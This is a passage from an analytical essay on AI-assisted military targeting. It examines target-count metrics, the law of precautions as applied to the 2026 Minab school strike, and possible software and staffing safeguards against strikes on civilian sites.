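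Volume also affected what senior officers knew. Former officials told the Post that reports to commanders didn't indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. Without that information, commanders couldn't learn which source made more mistakes. Two former senior leaders also said that the emphasis on technology had eroded the intelligence unit's "culture of warning", in which junior analysts could take a concern straight to the top. Such warnings don't add to a target count, but the two leaders considered the erosion of this culture a significant reason for the surprise of 7 October.

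### Points in Ukraine and goals in Europe

Ukraine rewards its drone units with points for hits on Russian forces. Under a scheme the government introduced in 2024, a unit uploads video of a strike, officials confirm it, and the unit can exchange its points for drones and other equipment. In 2025 a destroyed tank was worth 40 points and a damaged one 20.

The points scheme is a better measure than a count of nominations. Units have to show that they hit something, and the government can change how many points each target earns when its priorities change, so the points stay somewhat tied to the war's objectives. The scheme also sends drones to units that have used them well. But as Goodhart's law would predict, it gives units a reason to prefer targets that are easy to film and confirm, and to finish off a damaged vehicle instead of searching for a hidden headquarters.

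Something similar may happen without a points scheme. Tollast and colleagues mention evidence from Ukraine that hunting for drone crews can divert reconnaissance from more damaging work, such as finding supply hubs, but they don't connect this with the scheme. A drone crew that is killing soldiers today is an urgent target for any army, and officers might neglect the supply hub even if it earned more points.

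British officials have at least outlined a numerical goal. Slides for companies working on the Digital Targeting Web include the goal of "XX targets in XX time". The blanks may mean that the ministry hadn't chosen the numbers or didn't want to publish them. The quoted goal includes a quantity and a deadline but not what the strikes should achieve. Officials who work on the policy told Tollast and colleagues that they want more speed and capacity "while maintaining quality". But quality is harder for a contractor to demonstrate than targets per hour, which it can show at a trade fair, because it might take a war to show that the targets were the right ones.

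The unnamed European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or about one every 29 seconds. That is less alarming than wanting to strike that many, and a long list could even improve the final choice if staff then discard most of the targets. But a headquarters with 3,000 identified targets and 500 missiles could come under pressure to use all 500.

### Objectives and results

Deliberate targeting counters this pressure because staff tie each target to an objective before the strike and assess the result afterwards. The assessment should also test their reasons for choosing the target. Tollast and colleagues point out that success can remove the need for further attacks on similar targets, while failure may mean that the staff misunderstood the enemy and need a different approach.

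A commander can ask what each of ten targets does for the enemy, but with 500 the staff are likely to put the same sentence in every folder, such as "supports enemy command and control". Every target then has an objective on paper, but the sentence doesn't help anyone reject a target. A better test is whether the staff would drop the target if they had already achieved the objective. If a strike on one of four bridges stops an army, the other three don't need to be hit. But a staff that had promised to hit four targets would have to explain why it hit only one, even though it achieved the objective with fewer strikes than planned.

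Assessment suffers for more practical reasons. If an analyst needs an hour to study the result of each strike, 1,000 strikes a day require about 42 analysts on duty at all times. The analysts also need new images, and the drones that could film yesterday's strikes are often looking for tomorrow's targets. A commander under pressure to strike more will be tempted to use the drones to find targets, since a missing assessment doesn't lower the target count.

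The delay before results appear makes this worse. A headquarters can announce the number of strikes the same evening. But the coalition needed months to estimate how much its bombing had cut Islamic State's oil income, and for most of that time the strike count was the only number available.

Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, thinks the lack of checking afterwards is a bigger risk than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. He told Newsweek's Tom O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) also quotes his complaint that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them"; a ministry that specifies "XX targets in XX time" will get software that produces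 targets.

Dorsey similarly wants armed forces to measure civilian harm the same way before and after a strike, so that they can compare the estimate with the result and correct the next estimate. Few armies have put as much effort into studying the effects of strikes on civilians as the effects on the enemy. The article also describes how a number meant as a safeguard can become an allowance. American commanders used to have a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which they had to ask a superior. The cut-off was meant to prompt closer scrutiny, but Dorsey argues that it also influenced what officers considered acceptable below it. The Pentagon had dropped it from doctrine by 2018.

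Dorsey's article is mainly a conceptual argument, and it probably underrates what numbers can do for civilians. An officer who reads an estimate of 12 deaths has to face a harm that "some risk to civilians" leaves vague. By counting mistaken identifications, Khan revealed a pattern that was missing from the military's own files. Target counts are a problem partly because they reward activity, and partly because few armed forces publish a count of mistakes beside them.

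### The case for volume

Some wars do require many strikes. Tollast and colleagues describe what a British brigade might face against a Russian combined arms army, a force several times its size. Headquarters alone would provide 40 to 45 potential targets, including reserve sites. One such army recently had 170 drone crews. The brigade's opponent would also have scores of guns and dozens of air defence systems, many of them moving, so there could be thousands of targets over thousands of square kilometres. A staff that can handle 25 targets a day would be overwhelmed before it had dealt with the drone crews.

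Hart makes this case most strongly. In a war with a state like Russia, he argues, NATO would have to keep attacking the enemy as a set of connected systems, which means hundreds of targets a day. He also treats targeting as a weapon of deterrence, arguing that a visible ability to strike at scale makes an enemy less likely to start a war. If he is right, publishing a large number could save lives by helping to prevent a war.

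Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, told the Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war will be and the fewer people will die. That could be true of rocket launchers in the first days of a conflict. But by the time his remark appeared, the war in Gaza had lasted 14 months and Gaza's health ministry had counted 45,000 dead.

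These arguments support the capacity to produce hundreds of targets a day, but not a requirement to produce that many. A hospital may want the capacity to treat 300 emergencies a day, but it would be strange to judge it by whether 300 people had been injured. An army can test its capacity in exercises and then use as much of it as the war requires.

Even in a large war, capacity won't help much if the strikes have no common purpose. Tollast and colleagues warn that fast, decentralised targeting could wear an enemy down without defeating it, because many units would hit whatever they found and none would attack what the enemy most depends on. Missiles are limited, and a few strikes on rail yards and bridges might achieve more than hundreds of strikes on drone crews that have already arrived, because they could keep drone units from getting within range.

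### Volume and victory in Iran

By July 2026 the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". O'Connor, who repeats the report from Axios, compares Cooper's statement with remarks by American leaders about Korea and Afghanistan, which both became long wars. Measured by targets struck, the campaign was almost complete, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz.

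An exhausted target list can mean that bombing has done all it can, or that the remaining threats were never on the list. A mobile launcher in an unknown tunnel doesn't reduce the percentage of known targets destroyed. If political leaders want the strikes to continue, the staff have to find new targets, and the quickest way is to accept candidates they had rejected. No public evidence shows that Central Command did this in Iran. However, The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) quotes Noah Sylvia, one of Tollast's co-authors, as saying early on, in March, that the faster tempo had put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly.

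Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He says targeting software serves mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and doesn't address whether more strikes lead to strategic success. He thinks the focus on how many targets American forces struck damaged their chances of a meaningful victory. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, also judges that air power failed in Iran, even with AI. Tollast and colleagues, slightly more cautiously, write that neither the war in Iran nor the one in Gaza can yet count as a strategic victory.

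Feldstein's claim about what leaders believed is hard to prove. Central Command published running totals, but it may have done so because reporters asked for them and the real assessments were secret. The outcome doesn't prove the claim either, because the United States failed to win in Vietnam without AI, and Iran might have held out just as well against a smaller campaign with better-chosen targets. O'Connor himself points to shifting objectives as a common cause of indecisive American wars, and if a government keeps changing its aims, no staff can tell which targets would achieve them.

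Counting results would be better than counting strikes, but it wouldn't solve the problem completely. If Iran fires fewer missiles, it may have lost its launchers or may be saving missiles for later. Tanker traffic through the strait is harder to fake and closer to what the United States wants, but it depends on insurers and shipowners as well as on bombing. A commander could reasonably report missile fire, tanker traffic and the number of strikes that hit the wrong thing alongside the number of targets struck.

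## Does the law allow thinner checks when the hurry is self-imposed?

The law of war allows a quicker check when there is less time, in both deliberate and dynamic targeting. It is less clear whether a commander can justify a quicker check when the commander's own plan caused the shortage of time, such as a decision to strike 1,000 targets in a day. No treaty directly covers this, and most lawyers who wrote about Minab discussed it only briefly.

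### Three duties

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout an operation, so their duty continues after somebody approves the target.

Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A naval building must therefore qualify on the day of the strike, and having qualified ten years earlier isn't enough. When in doubt whether a school, house or other normally civilian object is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

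The third duty, also in Article 57, is to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm.

The protocol doesn't use the words "deliberate" and "dynamic", and it applies the same duties to both kinds of targeting. What those duties require in practice depends on what is "feasible". Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains this as what is practicable or possible at the time, given the available information, technical means and time for checking. The law therefore requires more of a staff with three weeks than of one with twenty minutes.

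When time is short, a staff may search less, but when in doubt it must still presume that a normally civilian object is civilian. Suppose a staff has twenty minutes to examine a lorry beside a farmhouse and still can't tell whether it is a launcher. The staff has done everything feasible, but it may not attack, because a lorry is normally civilian and the doubt remains.

The presumption helps less when nobody is in doubt. At Minab the database described a naval building, so an officer who read only the record would have had no reason to apply the presumption. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that a school in session is not an ambiguous case. That is true of the building, but some of the officers involved may have seen only the record. The duty to verify matters more here because it obliges somebody to look beyond the record.

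### What the United States accepts

The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but much of it is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Kumar (2026), a lawyer at Human Rights Watch, writes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the United States accepts the general rule on precautions as customary law, and that the duty to verify binds it on the same basis.

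Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, commanders must actively take precautions, but the standard is diligence rather than doing everything possible. The manual used to deny that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. Since a 2023 update, it has described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine includes the duty to cancel or suspend an attack.

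The American presumption is broader than the protocol's in one way, because it applies even when nobody has a particular doubt. But a ten-year-old database entry is also "available information", and an officer could honestly think it indicates a military objective.

Governments differ more over how much information an attacker has to collect. Kumar writes that Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, France and the Netherlands interpret the law as requiring accurate intelligence before an attack, including where protected objects are and how civilians in the area live. The American manual instead requires people using force to judge targets "in good faith based on the information available to them at the time". American forces often collect such intelligence, but the manual's wording emphasizes it less.

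A commander who hurries by choice may leave officers no time to collect more information. That doesn't break the law if the law only governs how officers treat the information they have, but it could if the law also requires them to collect information.

### A circumstance or a choice?

If a launcher will drive away in twenty minutes, the attacker can't control how little time there is to check it, but a building that has stood in the same place for years sets no such deadline. Just Security accepts that feasibility depends partly on time, but finds relying on years-old data about a fixed site hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible, especially when ordinary satellite pictures showed the site's new use.

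If a commander with 20 reviewers wants to strike 1,000 buildings within a day, each building gets less than half an hour of one person's time. A reviewer who uses that time well has done everything feasible for a reviewer. But the commander could have chosen 240 buildings and allowed two hours for each. The short check may therefore be lawful for the reviewer but still put the commander in breach of the law.

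The protocol supports looking at both people, because it places the duty on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. Kumar quotes commentators who argue that the duty to gather information in advance can extend to the top of the chain of command, since senior commanders can order measures that junior ones have no authority to order. Kumar also argues that any reasonable commander would have satellite pictures updated regularly, so that forces don't have to act blindly when time is short. Völkerrechtsblog cites a report on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, written for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal. The report held that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets.

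Similarly, under the general law on state responsibility, a state can't excuse a breach by pleading necessity if it helped to create the emergency. The comparison is imperfect, because necessity is an excuse for breaking a rule, while feasibility is part of the rule itself. But it would be odd if a commander could reduce a legal duty just by setting an earlier deadline.

### The case for a massed first strike

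Commanders usually have a military reason for speed. If an attacker destroys the enemy's launchers, radars and headquarters in the first hours, the enemy may never fire many of its missiles at troops or cities. An attacker that takes ten days to strike 1,000 targets, rather than one day, gives the enemy nine more days to hide the remaining ones, as Iraq hid its mobile missiles in 1991.

When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that what is feasible depends on military as well as humanitarian considerations. On this reading, surprise is a military consideration, and a commander may give up some checking to achieve it. The law has also never required armies to fight slowly. A judge who asked whether a campaign really needed 1,000 targets on its first day would be second-guessing strategy, probably with less information than the commander had.

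The report on the 1999 bombing also offers some support. It advised against judging precautions by a single incident, because measures that work in a very high percentage of cases may be adequate even if they sometimes fail. An editor's note to Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, makes a related argument about Iran. By late March the United States and Israel had struck over 15,000 targets and reportedly killed about 1,400 Iranians, which the editor considered remarkably few for so many strikes. But a death toll is a poor measure of how well targets were verified, because a mistaken strike on an empty building doesn't add to it.

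The military arguments justify striking quickly better than they justify checking quickly. The attacker chooses the date a war starts, so it can check the first day's targets beforehand. Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal service, writes that the long build-up before the Iran war gave planners "every incentive and opportunity" to choose those targets with great care. Haste is a more convincing excuse later in a campaign, when the enemy's attacks partly determine the pace and the prepared targets have run out.

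A commander can also strike only the targets that reviewers have properly checked. If they have checked 900 of 1,000 by the day of the attack, holding back the other 100 loses the benefit of surprise only for those 100. That loss may be serious if they include a missile battery. It is smaller for a storehouse, although the enemy might empty it overnight.

On the fairest reading of the law, a commander's own timetable affects which checks are feasible only if the military reason for it applies to the particular target. The need to destroy a launcher before it fires would not excuse a rushed check on an unrelated office building. This reading is an argument about how to apply the word "feasible" and is not a settled rule.

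Software can also make more checking feasible. If a program can fetch a recent picture of every building on a list within minutes, a staff that didn't look at one is harder to excuse. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview with the researcher Marta Bo, points out that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. Bo argues that if Maven was used at Minab, failing to set up these functions would itself breach the duty to take precautions. Völkerrechtsblog argues that commanders must verify the reliability of the software as well as the target, and that having a person make the final decision isn't enough to meet this duty.

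### Mistake, breach or recklessness at Minab

Lawyers have considered three descriptions of the strike on the school. It was an honest mistake if the officers checked properly and reasonably believed that the building was naval. It was a breach of precautions if they believed this but had not done what was feasible to verify it. It was reckless if somebody knew of a serious risk that a target was civilian and went ahead anyway.

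Sources disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks the law. Boothby writes that the strike appears to have breached the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects. Just Security also treats the ban on attacking civilian objects as objective, but notes that for the United States a reasonable belief held in good faith is enough to comply. The American manual adds that "mere poor military judgment", including mistakes that kill civilians, does not by itself violate the duty to take precautions. The American position is sensible for careful staffs who are deceived or unlucky, but it doesn't help an officer whose belief was unreasonable because nobody had checked.

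The case for a breach of the duty to take precautions is stronger, and most published analyses support it. Just Security considers the failure to verify the building a violation in itself, separate from hitting a civilian object. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International both concluded that American forces failed to take feasible precautions.

Boothby was more cautious, and in March listed questions for the military's inquiry, including whether any information available beforehand suggested that the building might be a school, and whether such doubts reached the people who decided on the attack. Judging by the later reports about the analyst's 2019 note, there was such information, but the doubts did not reach those people.

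Völkerrechtsblog mentions the fast pace of the war's opening phase as an explanation for the missing recheck. That hurry was self-imposed, and it is a weak excuse at Minab because the building had been a school for about ten years and the United States had spent 30 days assembling its forces.

The duty to cancel is harder to assess. More than one missile hit the school, so Just Security asks whether anybody reassessed the target after the first. If the missiles arrived less than a minute apart, as one teacher remembered, there was almost no time to reassess. The important decision would then have been the earlier one, to send several missiles without planning to check the result of the first.

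Commentators disagree most about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Just Security concluded in March that the strike fell well short of one, because the International Criminal Court's founding treaty generally requires intent and knowledge, and nobody involved seemed to have known about the school. Kumar argues for a wider test. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts reckless acts as wilful in its study of customary law, and in 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. American military lawyers usually take "wilfully" to mean deliberately. The same conduct could therefore be a war crime before an international court but not under the usual American approach.

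In April, more than 100 international law experts based in the United States judged that the strike probably violated the law of war and that it could be a war crime if evidence showed that those responsible had been reckless.

Bo makes the strongest claim, in a piece published by the Asser Institute. She accepts that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but says it can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She thinks the failure at Minab was so plain that it would be hard to argue that the targeting staff neither intended an unlawful attack nor consciously accepted the risk of one. That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Anyone who looked at a recent picture would have seen the playground, but that doesn't show that anyone looked. Someone who never opened the picture may have been grossly negligent without knowingly accepting a risk.

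These analyses all predate CNN's July report that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about out-of-date intelligence. The report makes recklessness more plausible, because a commander who knows that records are old and skips the recheck to save time has accepted some risk. But according to Just Security, holding commanders responsible would require evidence that somebody had specifically warned them of the misclassification, and the warnings CNN described apparently covered only the age of the intelligence.

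The risk of approving a civilian target grows with the number of targets approved. Suppose 1 percent of the targets with an age warning are really civilian (an invented rate). A commander who approves one of them has a 1 percent chance of approving a civilian target, but a commander who approves 100 has about a 63 percent chance of approving at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Lawyers normally assess each attack separately, so they could find every approval defensible even though the commander should have expected the list to include a home or a school. A commander who chooses the size of the list also chooses this combined risk, which is a good reason to consider the whole list when judging recklessness.

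### The UN mission's finding

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran went further than most earlier analyses. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to the paragraph quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). The mission acknowledged that the United States had not answered its requests for information or fully disclosed the results of the US investigation. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

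Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, says the mission saw the Minab strike as a reckless failure to verify the target. The mission also examined a strike the same day that killed at least 22 people at a sports complex in Lamerd. According to Rona, it considered that attack disproportionate because the weapon chosen scatters fragments over a wide area.

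Even lawyers who are not defending the United States have criticized the finding on Minab. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. A writer on Opinio Juris called the war crimes analysis unconvincing, but had no doubt that both the United States and Israel had committed war crimes during the conflict.

One difficulty is that "indiscriminate" normally describes an attack that isn't aimed at a specific military objective, such as shelling a whole town. The missiles at Minab were precise and hit the building on the target list. The mission's label makes sense if a force can't be said to have aimed at a military objective when it didn't find out what the building was. But then every attack on a misidentified target would be indiscriminate, unless the label also requires something further, such as recklessness. The finding therefore depends heavily on what the commanders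 knew, and most of that evidence is in the unpublished American investigation.

The mission did not adopt the Iranian government's position. In March Iran's Foreign Ministry called the destruction of the school "deliberate and wanton", but the public evidence points to a false record rather than a plan to kill children. Boothby thinks Iran clearly breached its own duty to protect civilians from the effects of attacks by putting a school so close to a military compound. Even if he is right, the attacker still had a duty to verify the building.

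### Who could be held responsible?

Just Security suggests that an American court-martial for dereliction of duty would be more realistic than a war crimes trial. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and culpably failed to perform it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school.

This offence is poorly suited to self-imposed hurry. It requires a particular person to have neglected a particular task, such as updating a record, and that person could easily be a junior analyst with too many targets to review. Choosing a fast tempo is much harder to describe as neglecting a task. The offence also covers only people in uniform, so it could not apply to a civilian defence secretary or a president who set the timetable.

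A state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is convicted. Kumar notes that a government that violates the laws of war must make full reparation, whereas the payments the Pentagon has made after some earlier strikes admit no wrongdoing. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN mission called for full compensation for the victims. If the strike broke the law, the United States would owe the families full compensation even if investigators could not trace the failure to any one officer.

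## Can software put the checks back?

Software could restore some of the lost checks, and it might have saved the school at Minab. An analyst had already recorded a doubt about the building, and public data showed it was a school. A program can compare thousands of targets with sources like these overnight. Whether that protects anyone depends mainly on what staff must do when the program finds a mismatch.

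### What a program could check

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope better-connected systems and more AI will reduce errors. It describes one possible check, an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. The program would check whether a public map or the no-strike list shows a school, clinic or embassy at a target's coordinates. If the target folder describes a naval building and the map shows a primary school, the program would send the case to a reviewer. A similar comparison might have flagged the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, whose new address was in the phone book.

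A program could also compare the latest satellite picture with the one in the folder, looking for a new wall or a football pitch, and flag any target that has no recent picture. It could repeat this every night for a whole target bank.

The program could save a lot of labour. Suppose a bank has 13,000 entries and, to use invented rates, 1 percent of them (130) are actually civilian, and the program flags 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Reviewers would have about 760 cases to examine, 117 of them real errors. At two hours each, that takes 1,520 hours, compared with 26,000 hours for the whole bank. Three reviewers on duty around the clock would finish in about three weeks, less than the 30-day build-up before the Iran war.

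Software can also record who approved a target, what evidence they opened and which program proposed it. Maven has used models besides Claude, so an investigator tracing a mistake would need to know which one had been involved. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief swore in a June court filing that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to Maven's work on 2,000 targets over 96 hours.

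A program that only objects to targets is safer than one that proposes them. If it wrongly objects, staff lose time and may miss a launcher, but they don't bomb a home because of it. Retired commanders tend to make a different distinction. Task & Purpose reports that Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, favours using AI in target selection because it can search large amounts of data quickly. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, says the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. But a program that proposes 1,000 targets to 20 reviewers only supports the kill chain, and it can still leave the reviewers too little time to check the targets.

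### What it would miss

In the invented bank, the program misses 13 civilian sites, and automation bias could lead reviewers to look at those less carefully than before.

Public maps are also incomplete, especially in poor or rural areas, and they don't show displaced families sheltering in an otherwise empty house, as in Hawija. An enemy could also try to get a headquarters labelled as a kindergarten. A mismatch should therefore lead someone to check the building, but shouldn't automatically remove it from the target list.

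Image-recognition programs can fail in unfamiliar conditions. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Current versions are probably much better, but a program that looks for playgrounds would still need testing on images of the kinds of towns where a force expects to fight.

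There seems to be no public description of how the features Palantir added to Maven after Minab work, or how many errors they catch. The most important uncertainty is whether a warning now blocks a strike, because commanders bypassed the warnings they received before Minab.

### Early Maven in Somalia

The closest thing to a test of AI targeting in the field is a before-and-after comparison of American strikes in Somalia. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses records from Airwars, which has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007. It compares strikes before and after December 2017, when Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase where American special forces were stationed. The version Airwars published, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), attributes that date to Katrina Manson's book.

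The counts below come from a summary of Bot Mutiny's article *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

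Most of the additional deaths reflect the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the increase in strikes and 19 reflect the higher toll per strike. The change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is weak evidence that the underlying risk rose, because with so few strikes, a gap of that size would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time even if the risk had stayed the same.

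Maven could have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since finding more targets was one of its purposes. But the rules changed too. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions. Before that, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Bot Mutiny also notes, citing the same article, that more junior officers could approve strikes and that the military relied more on private contractors.

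The March decision also falls inside the "before" period, so the looser rules applied for about nine of those 24 months. It would be better to compare three periods: before March 2017, from March to December, and after Maven arrived. If the toll per strike had already risen by the autumn, Maven couldn't be the original cause. Even with this comparison, researchers would not know which strikes used the software, because that is classified. Shabibi accepts that AI's role is close to impossible to establish from the available cases.

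The study therefore doesn't show that Maven killed more civilians, but it weakens the claim that the software was already protecting them. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The early system was built to find targets, though, and nobody had set it up to compare them with maps or block old entries, so its record in Somalia is little evidence of whether those safeguards would work.

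According to Bot Mutiny, the article included no response from the Pentagon. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply gave no figures. Newer versions will be harder to study in Somalia because the command of American forces there stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025. Those forces had acknowledged 106 air strikes in 2026 by early December, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026).

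### Evidence from Syria and Iraq

Shabibi also describes a strike in Barisha, Syria, in October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, but the detection could not establish who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

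The evidence is less clear for the strikes of February 2024, when the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three people at an American base in Jordan. Airwars reports that Central Command's chief technology officer credited Maven with helping to identify the targets. Late that year the military judged it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. If the count is complete, two deaths would be a low toll for so many targets. But staff had several days to prepare, and there is no comparable set of strikes without Maven. Showing that the software reduces harm would require that comparison, and nobody seems to have published one.

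### Can safeguards speed targeting up?

The team building Britain's Digital Targeting Web has as one of its principles that safeguards must "accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues object that extra steps take time. In a passage that UK Defence Journal quotes, they argue that even an automated safeguard can no more speed up targeting than friction can speed up a moving object.

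A check can save time overall if it comes early enough. Suppose analysts nominate 100 targets, 20 of them mistaken, and specialists need an hour to choose the weapons for each. Checking each target for five minutes at the start takes a little over eight hours in total. If the checks remove 15 of the mistaken targets, they save the specialists 15 hours. Every good target waits five minutes longer, but the headquarters finishes nearly seven hours sooner.

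Some decisions can also be made before the battle. Tollast and colleagues suggest that ministers who can't approve every strike could set more precise limits for the officers who do. If a minister has already decided that nobody may attack a dam or a power station without asking London, a junior officer doesn't have to spend time finding out whether London must approve the attack. Shared lists could help allies in the same way. UK Defence Journal reports that one country's system might currently record a risk to civilians at a site that an unconnected allied system shows as a legitimate target.

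So the British principle is reasonable advice for engineers who design checks, but it would be dangerous as a test of whether a check should exist. Sometimes the most useful result of a legal review is that nobody fires, which always constrains tempo. A program manager who took the wording literally could remove the one review that stops strikes and keep those that approve everything quickly.

Some of the practitioners Tollast and colleagues interviewed went further and doubted that Britain needs such rigorous safeguards. They argued that enemies don't feel bound by the rules, so slowing down to follow them puts one's own side at unacceptable risk. The fear is serious because a brigade under Russian artillery fire can lose soldiers in the minutes its headquarters spends on a review.

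A gun firing from an open field needs little review, because there is little doubt about what it is. Long checks are mostly for buildings whose purpose is unclear, and these are less often an immediate threat. The duty to verify a target still applies when the other side ignores it. Even an officer who cares only about winning has a military reason to check, because a missile that destroys a school does nothing to stop a Russian brigade.

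### Comparing the remedies

A force could add several checks while keeping the software. The figures below are invented and based on the same round numbers as before, 1,000 targets to strike in a day and two hours for a full review.

An expiry date would keep a target off any order once its evidence is too old, even if the commander wants to strike it. The limit could be a year for a missile silo and a week for a rented house. This is the most direct answer to Minab. It would fail if a reviewer could renew the date with a click, so each renewal should require a newer source than the last one. For a launcher about to fire, a senior officer could override the block by giving a written reason.

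A cap on approvals would limit how many targets one reviewer may pass in a shift. A cap of 12 in eight hours allows an average of 40 minutes each, and 1,000 targets a day would need 84 reviewer shifts. The tempo would then depend on the number of reviewers, which may be why commanders would dislike the cap. Reviewers could still approve 12 targets in the first hour and do nothing for the rest of the shift. A commander could also assign untrained people as reviewers.

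In independent sampling, a separate team picks approved targets at random and checks them again using fresh sources. If 20 of the 1,000 targets are wrong and the team samples 100, it has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one error. On average it would find two and miss the other 18, so sampling is better at revealing that a list is bad than at protecting any particular building. It needs a rule for what happens when errors are found, for example that two errors in the sample stop the whole list until staff have reviewed it. If the team samples targets that the software hasn't flagged, it also learns what the software misses.

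Keeping separate records for deliberate and dynamic strikes would let a force learn which kind goes wrong more often, which the army divisions Odom observed couldn't do. This would take little effort, but it wouldn't prevent bad strikes on the day. The records should also show whether a program nominated the target. Shabibi could then have compared strikes with and without Maven, instead of two periods that also differed in several other ways.

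Restoring the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff would mean hiring about 180 people, judging by the reported 90 percent cut to fewer than 20, which is a small number for an organisation of its size. These specialists can ask when school starts or where displaced families have gone, which a target folder may not cover. They can also study what went wrong after a strike. But they couldn't examine every target in a campaign as large as the one in Iran, so they would do best with a program that picks out which targets to examine.

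| Measure | What it would catch | Would it have stopped the Minab strike? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date that blocks a strike | Old entries | Probably, if renewal required somebody to examine a new picture | Continuous rechecking, and some lost opportunities |
| Cap on approvals per reviewer | Rushed reviews | Only if the reviewer looked beyond the record | 84 shifts a day for 1,000 targets, or fewer strikes |
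| Independent sampling | Lists with many errors | A 10 percent chance of sampling the school, or more if other errors stopped the list | 200 hours of review for 100 targets |
| Separate records for each route | Patterns across many strikes | No | Very little |
| Restored civilian-protection staff | Civilians whom the record doesn't mention | Quite possibly, if they had reviewed the site | About 180 people |

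The expiry date is the best of these for stored targets, and software makes it practical. It does little for a newly detected vehicle, because the picture is only a minute old. For such targets, a force would gain more from people who have time to look and the authority to say no.

Human Rights Watch (2026) goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules and safeguards. This would remove much of the pressure to keep up with machine nominations, but it would not have corrected the false record at Minab. The wording seems to allow software that only raises objections, and a moratorium with that exception would be easier to defend than a ban on software that either nominates targets or objects to them.

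### Does American policy cover software that only nominates?

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, hardly applies to a program that only proposes targets. The directive, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and concerns weapons that can select and attack targets themselves. Maven produces a list of targets, and a person then orders a separate weapon to strike.

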